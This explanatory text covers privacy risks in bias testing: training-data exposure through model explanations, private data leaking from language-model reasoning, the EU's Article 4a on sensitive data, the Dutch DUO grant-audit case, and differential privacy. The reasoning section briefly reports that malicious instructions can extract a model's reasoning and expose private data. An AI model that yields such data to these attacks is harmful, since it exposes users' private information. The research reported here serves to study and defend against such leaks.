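The risk differs among people in the training data. A model can handle a typical customer through general patterns, but it may have to memorise an unusual one. Shokri and colleagues checked which people's own records were among the five most influential records the system showed to explain its prediction about them.

| Dataset and group | Share of the data | Members exposed |
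|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients, all | 100% | 63% |
| Children under about 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| White patients | 75% | 62% |
| African American patients | 19% | 66% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% |
| Census, all | 100% | 21% |
| White people | 86% | 21% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Aged about 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

Some gaps are wide. In the census data, Asian and Pacific Islander people were almost twice as likely to be exposed as white people. Other gaps rest on very few records. Each diabetes model had 2,000 training records, so 0.2% is about four children. The paper called the findings preliminary but troubling, because explanations are partly meant to protect minorities from biased decisions.

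Black people and the young were less exposed than average, so being in a minority doesn't always raise the risk. The census model predicted who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. About 25% of people in the data did, but only 12% of Black people and 3 of the 2,510 people under 20. The model could therefore predict a low income for most people in these groups from general patterns, with less memorising of individuals. This protection is doubtful, because a Black applicant with a high income would gain little from being hard to find in the training data if the model predicted a low income for her.

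Explanations can also reveal which group a person belongs to. In one of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues compared, researchers inferred race or sex from attributions, even when the model had never received that information. Other data acted as proxies, and the attributions revealed the pattern more clearly than the predictions did. A bank that leaves ethnicity out of its model to treat applicants equally may still disclose their ethnicity through its explanations.

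The quality of explanations can also differ between groups. In an invented example, a bank explains its model with a simpler surrogate model and checks whether the two agree on 1,000 applicants. They agree on 873 of 900 people from the majority and 77 of 100 from a minority. The bank could truthfully report 95% agreement, even though the surrogate's decision differs from the real one for 3% of the majority and 23% of the minority. A surrogate fitted as closely as possible to the whole population will tend to match the model better for the larger group.

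Shokri and colleagues suggest that minorities could face either explanations that expose their records or explanations of low quality. They measured exposure by group but did not compare explanation quality across groups. The suggestion is plausible, because a defence that hides whatever is unusual about a record may also remove information that an unusual applicant needs. A developer who reports only average leakage and average faithfulness would miss both problems.

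### Private data in a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text can help people follow how the model reached a result, but it also creates a new place for private data to appear. The data usually comes from the user's own files or messages and need not have been in the training data.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with 26 pieces of information, such as name, age and health conditions. The models had to decide whether to share a given piece in situations like booking a restaurant table, which requires a name but not an age. They were told to replace private data with placeholders while reasoning, but most of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained private data.

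In most of the leaks that the researchers examined, the model had repeated the private fact in its reasoning. When asked about the user's age, for example, it wrote down the age and then considered whether to share it. Longer reasoning reduced the private data in the final answers but increased it in the reasoning. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by about 12 percentage points.

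Private data in a model's reasoning does little harm if only the user reads it, but an assistant also deals with websites and other outsiders, who might see it. In tests on open models, reasoning spilled into the answer in 5.55% of cases. Malicious instructions could also extract the reasoning, and in about a quarter of cases this exposed private data that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be different for current ones.

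Green and colleagues stopped each model after its reasoning, replaced the private data in that reasoning with placeholders, and then let the model answer. On average, the answers became 3.13 percentage points better at protecting private data but 8.13 points worse at sharing what the task required.

Developers can instead hide the reasoning or show only a summary, but summaries can also leak secrets. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a secret password in its answers to unauthorised users, but often did so in the summaries of its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning completely makes it harder for users to spot mistakes and for outsiders to check how the system handles personal data. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial ones do not release their full reasoning.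 The public therefore knows less about leaks in systems that hide their reasoning.

A developer could reduce the conflict by showing the reasoning only to the user, but the answers could still reveal sensitive information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models that used several tools and could combine scattered information into sensitive conclusions. Some conclusions appeared only in the reasoning, but the final answers still leaked sensitive conclusions in 81.4% of cases with reasoning switched on, compared with 89.4% without it.

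## The EU rule on using sensitive data to test for bias

Developers can prevent many leaks by never collecting sensitive data. But if they don't know people's ethnic origin or health, they cannot directly measure whether a system disadvantages people on those grounds.

Suppose a firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applications, and the tool picks 230 of 1,000 applicants for interview. If the firm knew that 800 applicants belonged to the majority and 200 to an ethnic minority, it might find that the tool had picked 200 from the majority (25%) and 30 from the minority (15%). This gap wouldn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in their qualifications, but it would give the firm a reason to investigate. Without the ethnic data, the firm sees only the overall rate of 23%. The tool could discriminate even if it never receives anyone's ethnicity, because it may rely on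 proxies such as a postcode or a foreign school certificate.

The GDPR generally bars the firm from recording the sensitive data it needs to test for bias, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. The list of sensitive data in *Article 4a*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated AI Act, also includes union membership, genetic information and fingerprints used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so the firm can compare women with men under the ordinary rules. It needs an exception to record ethnic origin or disability. It could ask for explicit consent, but consent is valid only if people give it freely, and applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats the problem as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

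### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10 of the AI Act of 2024 requires the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market, to examine their data for bias and take measures against it. Hiring tools are generally high-risk. Article 10(5) let these providers use sensitive data if the work strictly required it. It did not cover systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, or deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as the employers in the example.

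In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this permission with a wider one, Article 4a. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly amends the AI Act. The proposed changes to the GDPR are in a separate package, which is not yet law. Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the new article replaced it a few days before any provider could have relied on it.

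Both versions rely on a GDPR exception for matters of "substantial public interest", on the grounds that finding and correcting bias protects people from discrimination. The exception lifts only the ban on using sensitive data, so the firm must still follow the rest of the GDPR, for example by telling applicants what it does with their answers.

### The six conditions

Under condition (a), the firm may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It could write pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and check whether the tool ranks them differently. This would show whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it marks down real minority applicants for foreign degrees or gaps in employment. Official statistics sometimes help instead, as they did with checks on Dutch student grants. Guessing ethnicity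 from surnames would probably not avoid the restriction, because a guess about an identifiable person's ethnicity is likely to count as sensitive data too.

Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use, so a promise in the privacy policy would not be enough. The firm could store ethnic origin in a separate database that the ranking program cannot read, to prevent the program from using it to choose candidates. The condition also requires state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere.

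Condition (c) also requires the firm to control and document access to the data. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see it. In practice, the firm might give access to two analysts and log every time they open the file.

Condition (d) bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the data. This complicates testing a hiring tool, because the employer usually receives the applications while the firm understands the model. If the employer collects ethnic data to run its own test under Article 4a, it cannot pass the records to the firm. The two can still exchange selection rates such as 25% and 15%, which identify nobody unless a group is tiny. If only one applicant was deaf, a selection rate of 0% for deaf applicants reveals that this person was rejected.

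Under condition (e), the firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The firm sets the retention period, but under the GDPR it may keep the data no longer than the purpose requires.

Finally, condition (f) requires the firm to explain, in the records the GDPR already requires it to keep, why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked. A data protection authority can demand to see these records, but applicants have no general right to see them.

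Even a firm that meets all six conditions may not get the data, because Article 4a does not oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity. Suppose only 50 of the 200 minority applicants answer a question about it. At a selection rate of 25% the tool would pick about 12 of them, and at 15% about 7. A difference of five people could easily be due to chance. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't, for instance because people who have faced discrimination are warier of the question.

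### A permission without a duty

Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same six conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The paragraph specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If an employer hires the people the tool ranks highly, and the firm trains the next version on those hires, a small gap between groups could grow with each round.

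Under its last sentence, paragraph 2 creates no obligation to detect or correct bias, so an employer may choose whether to test its hiring tool. Discrimination law applies either way, and an employer can break it unintentionally. But an employer that tests and finds a gap between groups has produced evidence that a rejected applicant might later use in court. Some employers with the most reason to suspect a problem may therefore decide not to test.

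A general duty would push thousands of organisations, including small companies with little experience of protecting sensitive information, to ask people about their ethnicity, health and religion. For a system that recommends films, the intrusion could easily outweigh the benefit. Lawmakers could have imposed the duty only on deployers of high-risk systems, where the case for it is much stronger, but they did not.

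### Can an outsider check the result?

Condition (d) protects applicants by limiting who can access their data, but it may also exclude independent auditors. The AI Act does not define "other parties", and the term has two plausible readings.

On the strict reading, the phrase covers everyone outside the firm, including a paid auditor and perhaps even the company that hosts its servers. The wording supports this, because lawmakers chose a different phrase from the GDPR's defined term "third party", which excludes contractors who handle data on an organisation's behalf. They also added "otherwise accessed", which seems to rule out letting an auditor look at the records on the firm's own computers.

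The narrower reading takes "other parties" to mean third parties as the GDPR defines them, so a contractor working under the firm's instructions could see the data. One argument for this reading is that few small companies run their own servers, so the strict reading would make the permission useless to many of them. Another is that condition (c) already requires confidentiality from anyone with access. However, an auditor who acts only on the firm's instructions is not very independent.

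On either reading, the permission in Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, not university researchers, journalists or campaign groups. A researcher who wants to test the hiring tool with real people's ethnic data needs another exception, such as the volunteers' explicit consent or national rules on research.

An auditor could instead write the test, let the firm run it and receive only the totals, so that no personal data would leave the firm. But the auditor would have to trust that the firm had used the right version of the tool and hadn't left out applicants who would make the results look worse. Regulators are in a better position because a data protection authority can demand the underlying records. Under the AI Act as amended, equality bodies can also get documentation about a system through the market surveillance authority. These powers are useful only if the firm has kept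 the records or documentation.

### Checking again after deletion

Suppose the firm finds the gap between 25% and 15%, retrains the tool, confirms that the rates are now 24% and 23%, and deletes the ethnic data as condition (e) requires. A year later, an employer starts using the tool for a new type of job. The overall selection rate stays about the same, but the firm can't tell whether the old gap has returned. To find out, it would have to justify collecting ethnic data again and ask a new set of applicants for it.

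The wording also leaves unclear when a firm must delete the data. A firm might argue that it has not "corrected" a bias until monitoring shows that the correction lasts, and that it can therefore keep the data until the retention period ends. A data protection authority might reply that each correction ends the need for the data used to make it, and that a firm cannot keep a register of people's ethnicity in case a new problem appears. The second view fits better with the requirement of strict necessity. But the first is more plausible for tools that a firm updates every few weeks, where repeatedly asking people for their data may be more intrusive than keeping one small, well-guarded sample.

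Condition (e) also has an odd result for a firm that finds no bias. The firm has nothing to correct, so the condition requires it to delete the data only at the end of the retention period, although the GDPR's general rules would probably require deletion sooner.

Deleting the sensitive data can harm the people the test was meant to protect. If a rejected applicant sues two years later, the firm may have only a summary as evidence that it fixed the problem. Keeping the test program, the model version and the group totals would help, and none of these has to identify anyone. A court or regulator could then check the arithmetic and repeat the test on new applicants, but could not verify the original records.

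### What the Commission and the authorities wanted

The European Commission proposed Article 4a on 19 November 2025. It argued for a wider rule because the old permission did not cover all the places where bias arises. For example, an employer can introduce bias by setting a hiring tool to favour graduates of certain universities, and the provider may never find out. Systems that are not classed as high-risk can also cause serious harm. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which could restrict people's rights or keep some groups from public services.

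The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They replied in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, which supported the extension in principle. They accepted that testing with sensitive data creates extra risks for the people whose data is used, but pointed out that undetected bias may put far more people at risk once a system is on the market. They also agreed that no list of high-risk systems could be complete.

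The authorities' objections concerned the limits of the exception, which they feared would be abused if it was too loose. The Commission's draft had dropped the word "strictly" from "strictly necessary". The hiring firm could easily argue that ethnic data is necessary for a better product, but it is harder to argue that the firm strictly needs the data to find a likely case of discrimination. The authorities also asked lawmakers to say clearly whether companies had a duty to test or only permission.

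| Issue | Commission's proposal | Authorities' advice | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of need | "Necessary" in paragraph 1, "necessary and proportionate" in paragraph 2 | "Strictly necessary" throughout | "Strictly necessary" throughout |
| Biases covered by paragraph 2 | Not clearly limited | Those that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | As advised |
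| Seriousness of the harm | No threshold | Serious enough to justify using sensitive data | No separate threshold |
| Examples outside the high-risk list | None | Several, in the preamble | Scoring of permit and licence applications |
| Duty to test under paragraph 2 | Unclear | Say clearly whether there is one | No duty |

The Commission therefore got the wider group of users it wanted, and the authorities got most of the limits they wanted. The main limit missing from the final law is the threshold. Without it, a company could use ethnic data to look for a bias likely to affect fundamental rights only slightly, though an authority could still find that the test was not strictly necessary. The joint opinion did not discuss outside audits or repeated checks after deletion, and the final law kept the two conditions that affect them.

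A privacy advocate could still object to the whole approach because each employer that tests its tools creates another file linking names or codes to ethnicity. A thief or a hostile government could misuse that file even if the employer means well. The six conditions lower this risk but don't remove it. The applicants in the test bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to people who apply later.

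### When the rules apply

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, the permission should apply from the date the AI Act applies, which was generally 2 August 2026. Both dates have passed, so companies can now use Article 4a.

The same regulation postponed the duty to examine data for bias to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission and lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. If the permission had stayed in Article 10, it would have been postponed too. Moving it lets providers test their systems before the duty begins.

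The duty may never apply to some systems. If the firm puts its hiring tool on the market before December 2027 and never changes the design significantly, the tool is exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Where the requirements do not apply, whether anyone tests an older hiring tool for ethnic bias depends largely on the firm and its customers.

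### Sensitive data that enters training by accident

The separate proposal to amend the GDPR deals with sensitive data that nobody meant to collect. A firm that trains its tool on old applications will find that some mention a disability, a trade union or a church youth group. A company that trains a chatbot on billions of web pages can hardly avoid such details. The Commission proposed an exception for such data in a new Article 9(2)(k), with safeguards in Article 9(5).

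*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) generally welcomed the idea of this exception but asked for the article itself to say that it covers only "incidental and residual" data. A company that needs sensitive data for its system to work would need a different exception. The opinion also opposed any reading that would cover what users type into a finished system, such as an illness that an applicant mentions to a recruitment chatbot. It asked lawmakers to explain how the exception relates to Article 4a, which covers a dataset that a company deliberately assembles and uses only to find and correct bias.

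The two rules could conflict for the hiring firm. If the firm discovers that 300 old applications mention a disability, the GDPR amendment would require it to remove those details. But the same details might help it check whether the tool rejects disabled people too often. Before deleting them, the firm would have to decide and document whether a bias test under Article 4a strictly required them.

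According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, the member states' October text allows sensitive data in training only if it is incidental and residual. A company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This is close to what the authorities had recommended.

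Critics have focused on another part of the same text, Article 88bis, which would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. *AI* (2026), a statement by the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' commercial interests would automatically override people's rights. It says the safeguards the member states added give no extra protection because they already apply to all data processing. By contrast, KIberblick says companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The authorities had thought the provision unnecessary because the GDPR already allows such use in some cases. They had advised lawmakers to spell out the weighing of interests if they kept it.

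None of this changes Article 4a, which is already law. The GDPR amendments still need the European Parliament's agreement. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps there were far apart in early October. Until the amendments take effect, a company that finds sensitive data in its training set must rely on the GDPR's existing exceptions.

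## Finding ethnic bias in Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home, so the agency checks where they live. Until June 2023, it used a risk profile to help choose whom to check. That month, journalists reported that the checks fell mainly on students from migrant families. Lawyers who had defended 376 students in such cases told the journalists that 367 of them (97.6%) had a migration background.

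DUO held no data on students' migration background, so it could not test this claim unless someone else supplied that data. It had little reason to collect the data itself, because a student's right to the grant does not depend on where their parents were born. The GDPR also generally bars organisations from recording ethnic origin.

### From a risk score to a home visit

DUO commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its report *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes the profile as a simple points system without machine learning. The profile scored students on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents received more points.

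Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the Dutch education ministry, sets out the four steps of a check:

1. A computer scored every student who received the grant and sorted them into six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and decided who should get a home visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours, then sent DUO a report.
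4. DUO judged the report. If it concluded that the student lived at home, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

Distance probably counted twice, because staff also had instructions to look for students who lived near their parents. In 2014, students registered 0 km from their parents had a risk score 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a home visit.

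DUO missed several chances to notice a problem. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In 2019, DUO examined whether the profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not, since migration background was not one of the factors. It apparently never asked whether the three factors acted as proxies for it. The factors had been public since 2012, but this openness did not help either. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about them.

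### How the statistics office supplied the missing data

Statistics Netherlands (CBS) already knew where students and their parents were born. At DUO's request, it linked this information to the records of the checks, as Ministerie van OCW's *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024) explains. CBS released only group totals, such as the number of high-risk students with parents from outside Europe. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and gave details only for groups of more than ten people. Neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual student's origin.

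Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to analyse more than 300,000 students from several years. The main group was the 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014, in the last year before a reform limited new grants to vocational students. A student had a "non-European migration background" if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The table shows the 2014 students at each stage of the checks, with approximate rates calculated from the audit's totals and ratios.

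| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background | Rate in that group | Rate among students of Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| High risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff | 2,810 | 63.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | 2.0% | Not given | Not given |

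Students' education level and distance from their parents' home explain the bias in the risk scores. In the two lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at research universities. The share was above 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 km away. Students with a non-European background also tended to be older, which partly offset the effects of education and distance.

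Staff then made the bias much worse. Even among students with a high risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. The totals for this comparison add up to 3,180 selected students instead of 2,810, probably because some visits never took place. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials and suggested that the work instructions could be responsible. For example, staff had to exclude shared student houses, which would shift visits towards students living elsewhere. But the auditors did not investigate how the bias arose, so their figures do not rule out prejudice. The 2010 report about surnames is a reason to suspect it.

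The pattern was less clear in 2019. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high score, partly because many who had been born abroad were put in a separate "unknown" category. DUO had no address for their parents, so it could not calculate the distance. Staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background as students of Dutch origin.

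### What the group totals cannot settle

The audit could not establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases found among them mostly to excessive checks. Excessive checks explain why DUO found more cases, but not why it found more per visit. Algorithm Audit's figures imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to these students (1,070 of 1,784) and 17% of visits to everyone else (170 of 1,026). Someone defending the checks could argue that staff had good grounds for choosing whom to visit, since weak grounds should have led to more visits where they found no misuse.

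However, "misuse" here means what DUO concluded from an inspector's report, and Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO later noticed "a certain bias" in those reports. If inspectors judged some students more harshly, the 60% figure includes that bias and cannot be used to rule it out. Random checks could have helped answer the question, but DUO had checked only 387 students at random in 2014 and 293 in 2017. It found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of them, or about 14 and 11 students, which is too few to compare groups.

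Even a real difference in misuse would not have justified the profile. The random checks gave too little evidence that education or age predicted misuse, and only some distances between students' and parents' addresses did. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely to be visited by an inspector who found no misuse.

Group totals have other limits. They are based on country of birth, which is not the same as ethnicity. CBS counts people as Dutch if they and both parents were born in the Netherlands, even if their grandparents were migrants, so the audit would miss bias against a third-generation student with a Turkish surname. The counts are also rounded to the nearest ten, which hardly matters for 248,650 students but does for small groups. In 2019, staff selected 40 students from the "unknown" category, 75% of whom had a non-European background. Because the total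 and the number with that background are both rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

This method also protects privacy only in a limited sense. DUO did not learn any individual's origin, but the method depends on the state's existing record of where residents and their parents were born. Careful rounding would not reassure someone who objects to that record. Still, the data existed throughout the years DUO used the profile, so the conflict between privacy and testing for bias was practical and avoidable. DUO and the ministry decided not to check for bias, and the delay harmed the students.

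### Repayments, damages and new checks

The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before CBS had supplied its figures. On 29 October, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use the evidence from a home visit because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process. The ministry expected to lose other cases for the same reason. In November, it decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost about 61 million euros, including 14 million for administration.

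The Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had processed students' data unlawfully, according to the IT news site Computable. The authority saw no objective justification for the three factors. Data protection law gave the regulator grounds to act against ethnic bias, even though it had also made that bias harder to measure.

In a letter of 2 April, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable for damages. About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no financial penalty will be offered 500 euros each. The roughly 10,000 who had to pay will be offered 2,000 euros plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment. Up to 4,000 more students, whom DUO visited during trials between 2009 and 2012, can apply. The ministry expects to spend 80 million euros, about half of it on administration,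 and to finish in 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to students who did live at home.

Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students at random. This treats everyone equally but finds far less misuse per visit. At the 3.6% rate of the 2014 random sample, DUO would need about 34,000 visits to find the 1,240 cases it recorded among that year's students. Nearly all of those visits would disturb people who had done nothing wrong. Less intrusive checks can ease this conflict. In 2025, DUO tried asking randomly chosen students for a document such as a rental contract, and many sent one. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that these checks will become permanent and that home visits should come later in the process.

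The ministry is also preparing a new risk model and has promised to test its factors for links with migration background, but it still lacks enough reliable data from past checks to validate one. However, a state commission against discrimination and racism recommended ending data-driven profiling in public services, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reported in June.

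### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

Organisations that cannot get help from a statistics office sometimes estimate ethnicity instead. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does this for housing ads in the United States. The Justice Department accused the company of using algorithms that relied partly on traits such as race and sex to decide who saw these ads. Even if a landlord chose a mixed audience, the algorithm could show the ad mostly to one group. Meta settled the case in June 2022 and introduced its Variance Reduction System the following January.

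The system estimates a person's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and places. For each racial group, the method multiplies the share of people with the same surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in the person's area. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live in the area. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The estimated probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.4), or about 82%. This calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

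Meta adds up such estimates for the people who have seen an ad and compares the result with the audience the advertiser chose. If the two differ, the system changes how strongly the ad competes for space in different people's feeds, then measures again. Meta uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the measurements. Noise that shifts a count by up to 10 either way barely matters if 300 of 1,000 viewers are Black, but if 15 of 50 are, the measured share could be anything from 10% to 50%.

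The Justice Department and Meta agreed that, by the end of 2023, the sex makeup of an ad's actual viewers should differ from that of its chosen audience by at most 10% for 91.7% of the housing ads covered. For estimated race, the same limit had to be met for 81.0% of the ads. Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real ads and reported in 2025 that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person. They criticised the targets for counting how often an ad appeared instead of how many people saw it, which meant that ten views by one Black user counted as much as one view each by ten Black users.

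A system can meet a target based on estimates even if the real gap is larger. The invented hiring tool selects 25% of 800 majority applicants and 15% of 200 minority applicants. If the estimate puts 60 people from each group into the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected, the measured rates become about 24% and 18%. The measured gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 6, although the tool has not changed. In practice, mistakes may also depend on income or neighbourhood, which can make the measured gap too small or too large.

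The DUO case provides a rough comparison with real data. Before the CBS figures were available, the consultancy PwC used the share of residents with a migration background in each postcode. PwC considered it plausible that DUO had checked students in areas with a high share more often than the risk profile would justify. To the ministry, the CBS figures suggested a stronger bias than PwC's study had, although the two methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Postcodes are probably a poor guide to the origin of students in particular, because many have just moved.

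Estimating people's ethnicity avoids asking them an intrusive question, but it happens without their involvement, and they cannot correct a mistake they don't know about. In the EU, the rules on sensitive data would probably still apply to the estimates. At DUO, estimation would also have meant sorting students by surname to find out whether staff were sorting them that way.

### Asking people to volunteer the information

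The third option is to ask people their ethnicity. They can refuse, and their own answers describe their ethnicity better than a surname or country of birth. For example, a third-generation student could say that she is Turkish Dutch. But the organisation must then protect a new file of sensitive data, and the results depend on who answers.

Suppose an agency checks 100 of 1,000 minority students and 40 of 1,000 majority students, so the true rates are 10% and 4%. It later asks all of them about their ethnicity. Only 20% of the checked minority students answer, because they no longer trust the agency, while half of the other students do. The replies would include 20 checked and 450 unchecked minority students, a rate of 4.3%. The rate among majority students would still be 4%. The gap would almost disappear, and a larger survey with the same response rates would have the same error.

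Self-selected samples can also exaggerate a gap. The lawyers' figure of 97.6% came from students who had found a lawyer. Among all students who formally objected to DUO's decisions in the years Algorithm Audit studied, 79% to 85% had a non-European background. The figures are not fully comparable because the lawyers also counted European backgrounds, but the lawyers' clients were probably not typical of everyone DUO had accused.

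An organisation can make it safer for people to answer by never holding their replies in readable form. In 2022, Meta began asking some American Instagram users about their race through the polling company YouGov, with outside institutions storing encrypted parts of the answers. A simplified version of this technique records "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, then splits each answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. Three answers of 1, 0 and 1 could become 64, 12 and −30 at one institution and −63, −12 and 31 at another. Neither institution can work out an answer from its own numbers, but their totals, 46 and −44, add up to 2, the number of people who said yes. The protection fails if the institutions combine their individual records instead of their totals.

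Such safeguards help only if people trust them, and an agency suspected of discrimination may find it hardest to convince the people whose answers it most needs. After the apology, the Dutch ministry wrote to about 5,000 students whom DUO had checked and invited them to discuss their experiences. Only 83 took part, though this may partly be because attending a meeting takes more effort than filling in a form.

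## Privacy protection that costs small groups more accuracy

The noise that Meta adds to its measurements matters most for ads with few viewers. Similarly, when a dataset contains a large group and a small one, differential privacy gives everyone's record the same formal protection, but the results are usually less accurate for the small group.

### What differential privacy guarantees

In 1977, Dalenius proposed that a published database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Watson (2026) explains in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* that no useful database can meet this goal. If a survey finds that 99 of 100 people in a postcode smoke, readers can guess that a particular resident smokes, even if she never took part.

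Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, only limits the effect of any one person's record. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under pure differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With an epsilon (ε) of 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a result that had a 10% chance without that record has at most about an 11% chance with it. With an epsilon of 8, the factor is nearly 3,000. Approximate differential privacy adds a tiny number, delta, to the upper bound on the probability, which allows rare exceptions to the e^ε limit.

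Adding random noise to a count is enough to meet the definition. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of 1. Statisticians often draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of noise of size x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 for an epsilon of 0.1.

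Suppose a hospital publishes how many patients in each of two groups had a complication, and the true rate is 10% in both.

| | Group of 10,000 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the complication | 1,000 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the privacy noise | 14 | 14 |
| The same noise as a share of the group | 0.14% | 14% |
| Ordinary sampling error | 0.3% | 3% |

The noise could easily turn the small group's 10 into 24 or −4, so only the large group gets a useful figure, even though the hospital treated both groups equally. Estimates for small groups are less certain anyway, because chance matters more in a small sample. But Watson's formulas show that privacy noise grows faster than sampling error as a group shrinks. In this example, the noise is about half the sampling error in the large group and almost five times the sampling error in the small one.

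### How private training works

Most neural networks learn through stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small random batch of examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce the error on each one. This set of changes is the example's gradient, and a longer gradient means the example has more influence on the model. The program averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch.

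The private version, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. The program calculates each example's gradient separately.
2. It clips any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, which means shortening it to the limit without changing its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the model and adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total. Training must stop when the total reaches the chosen epsilon.

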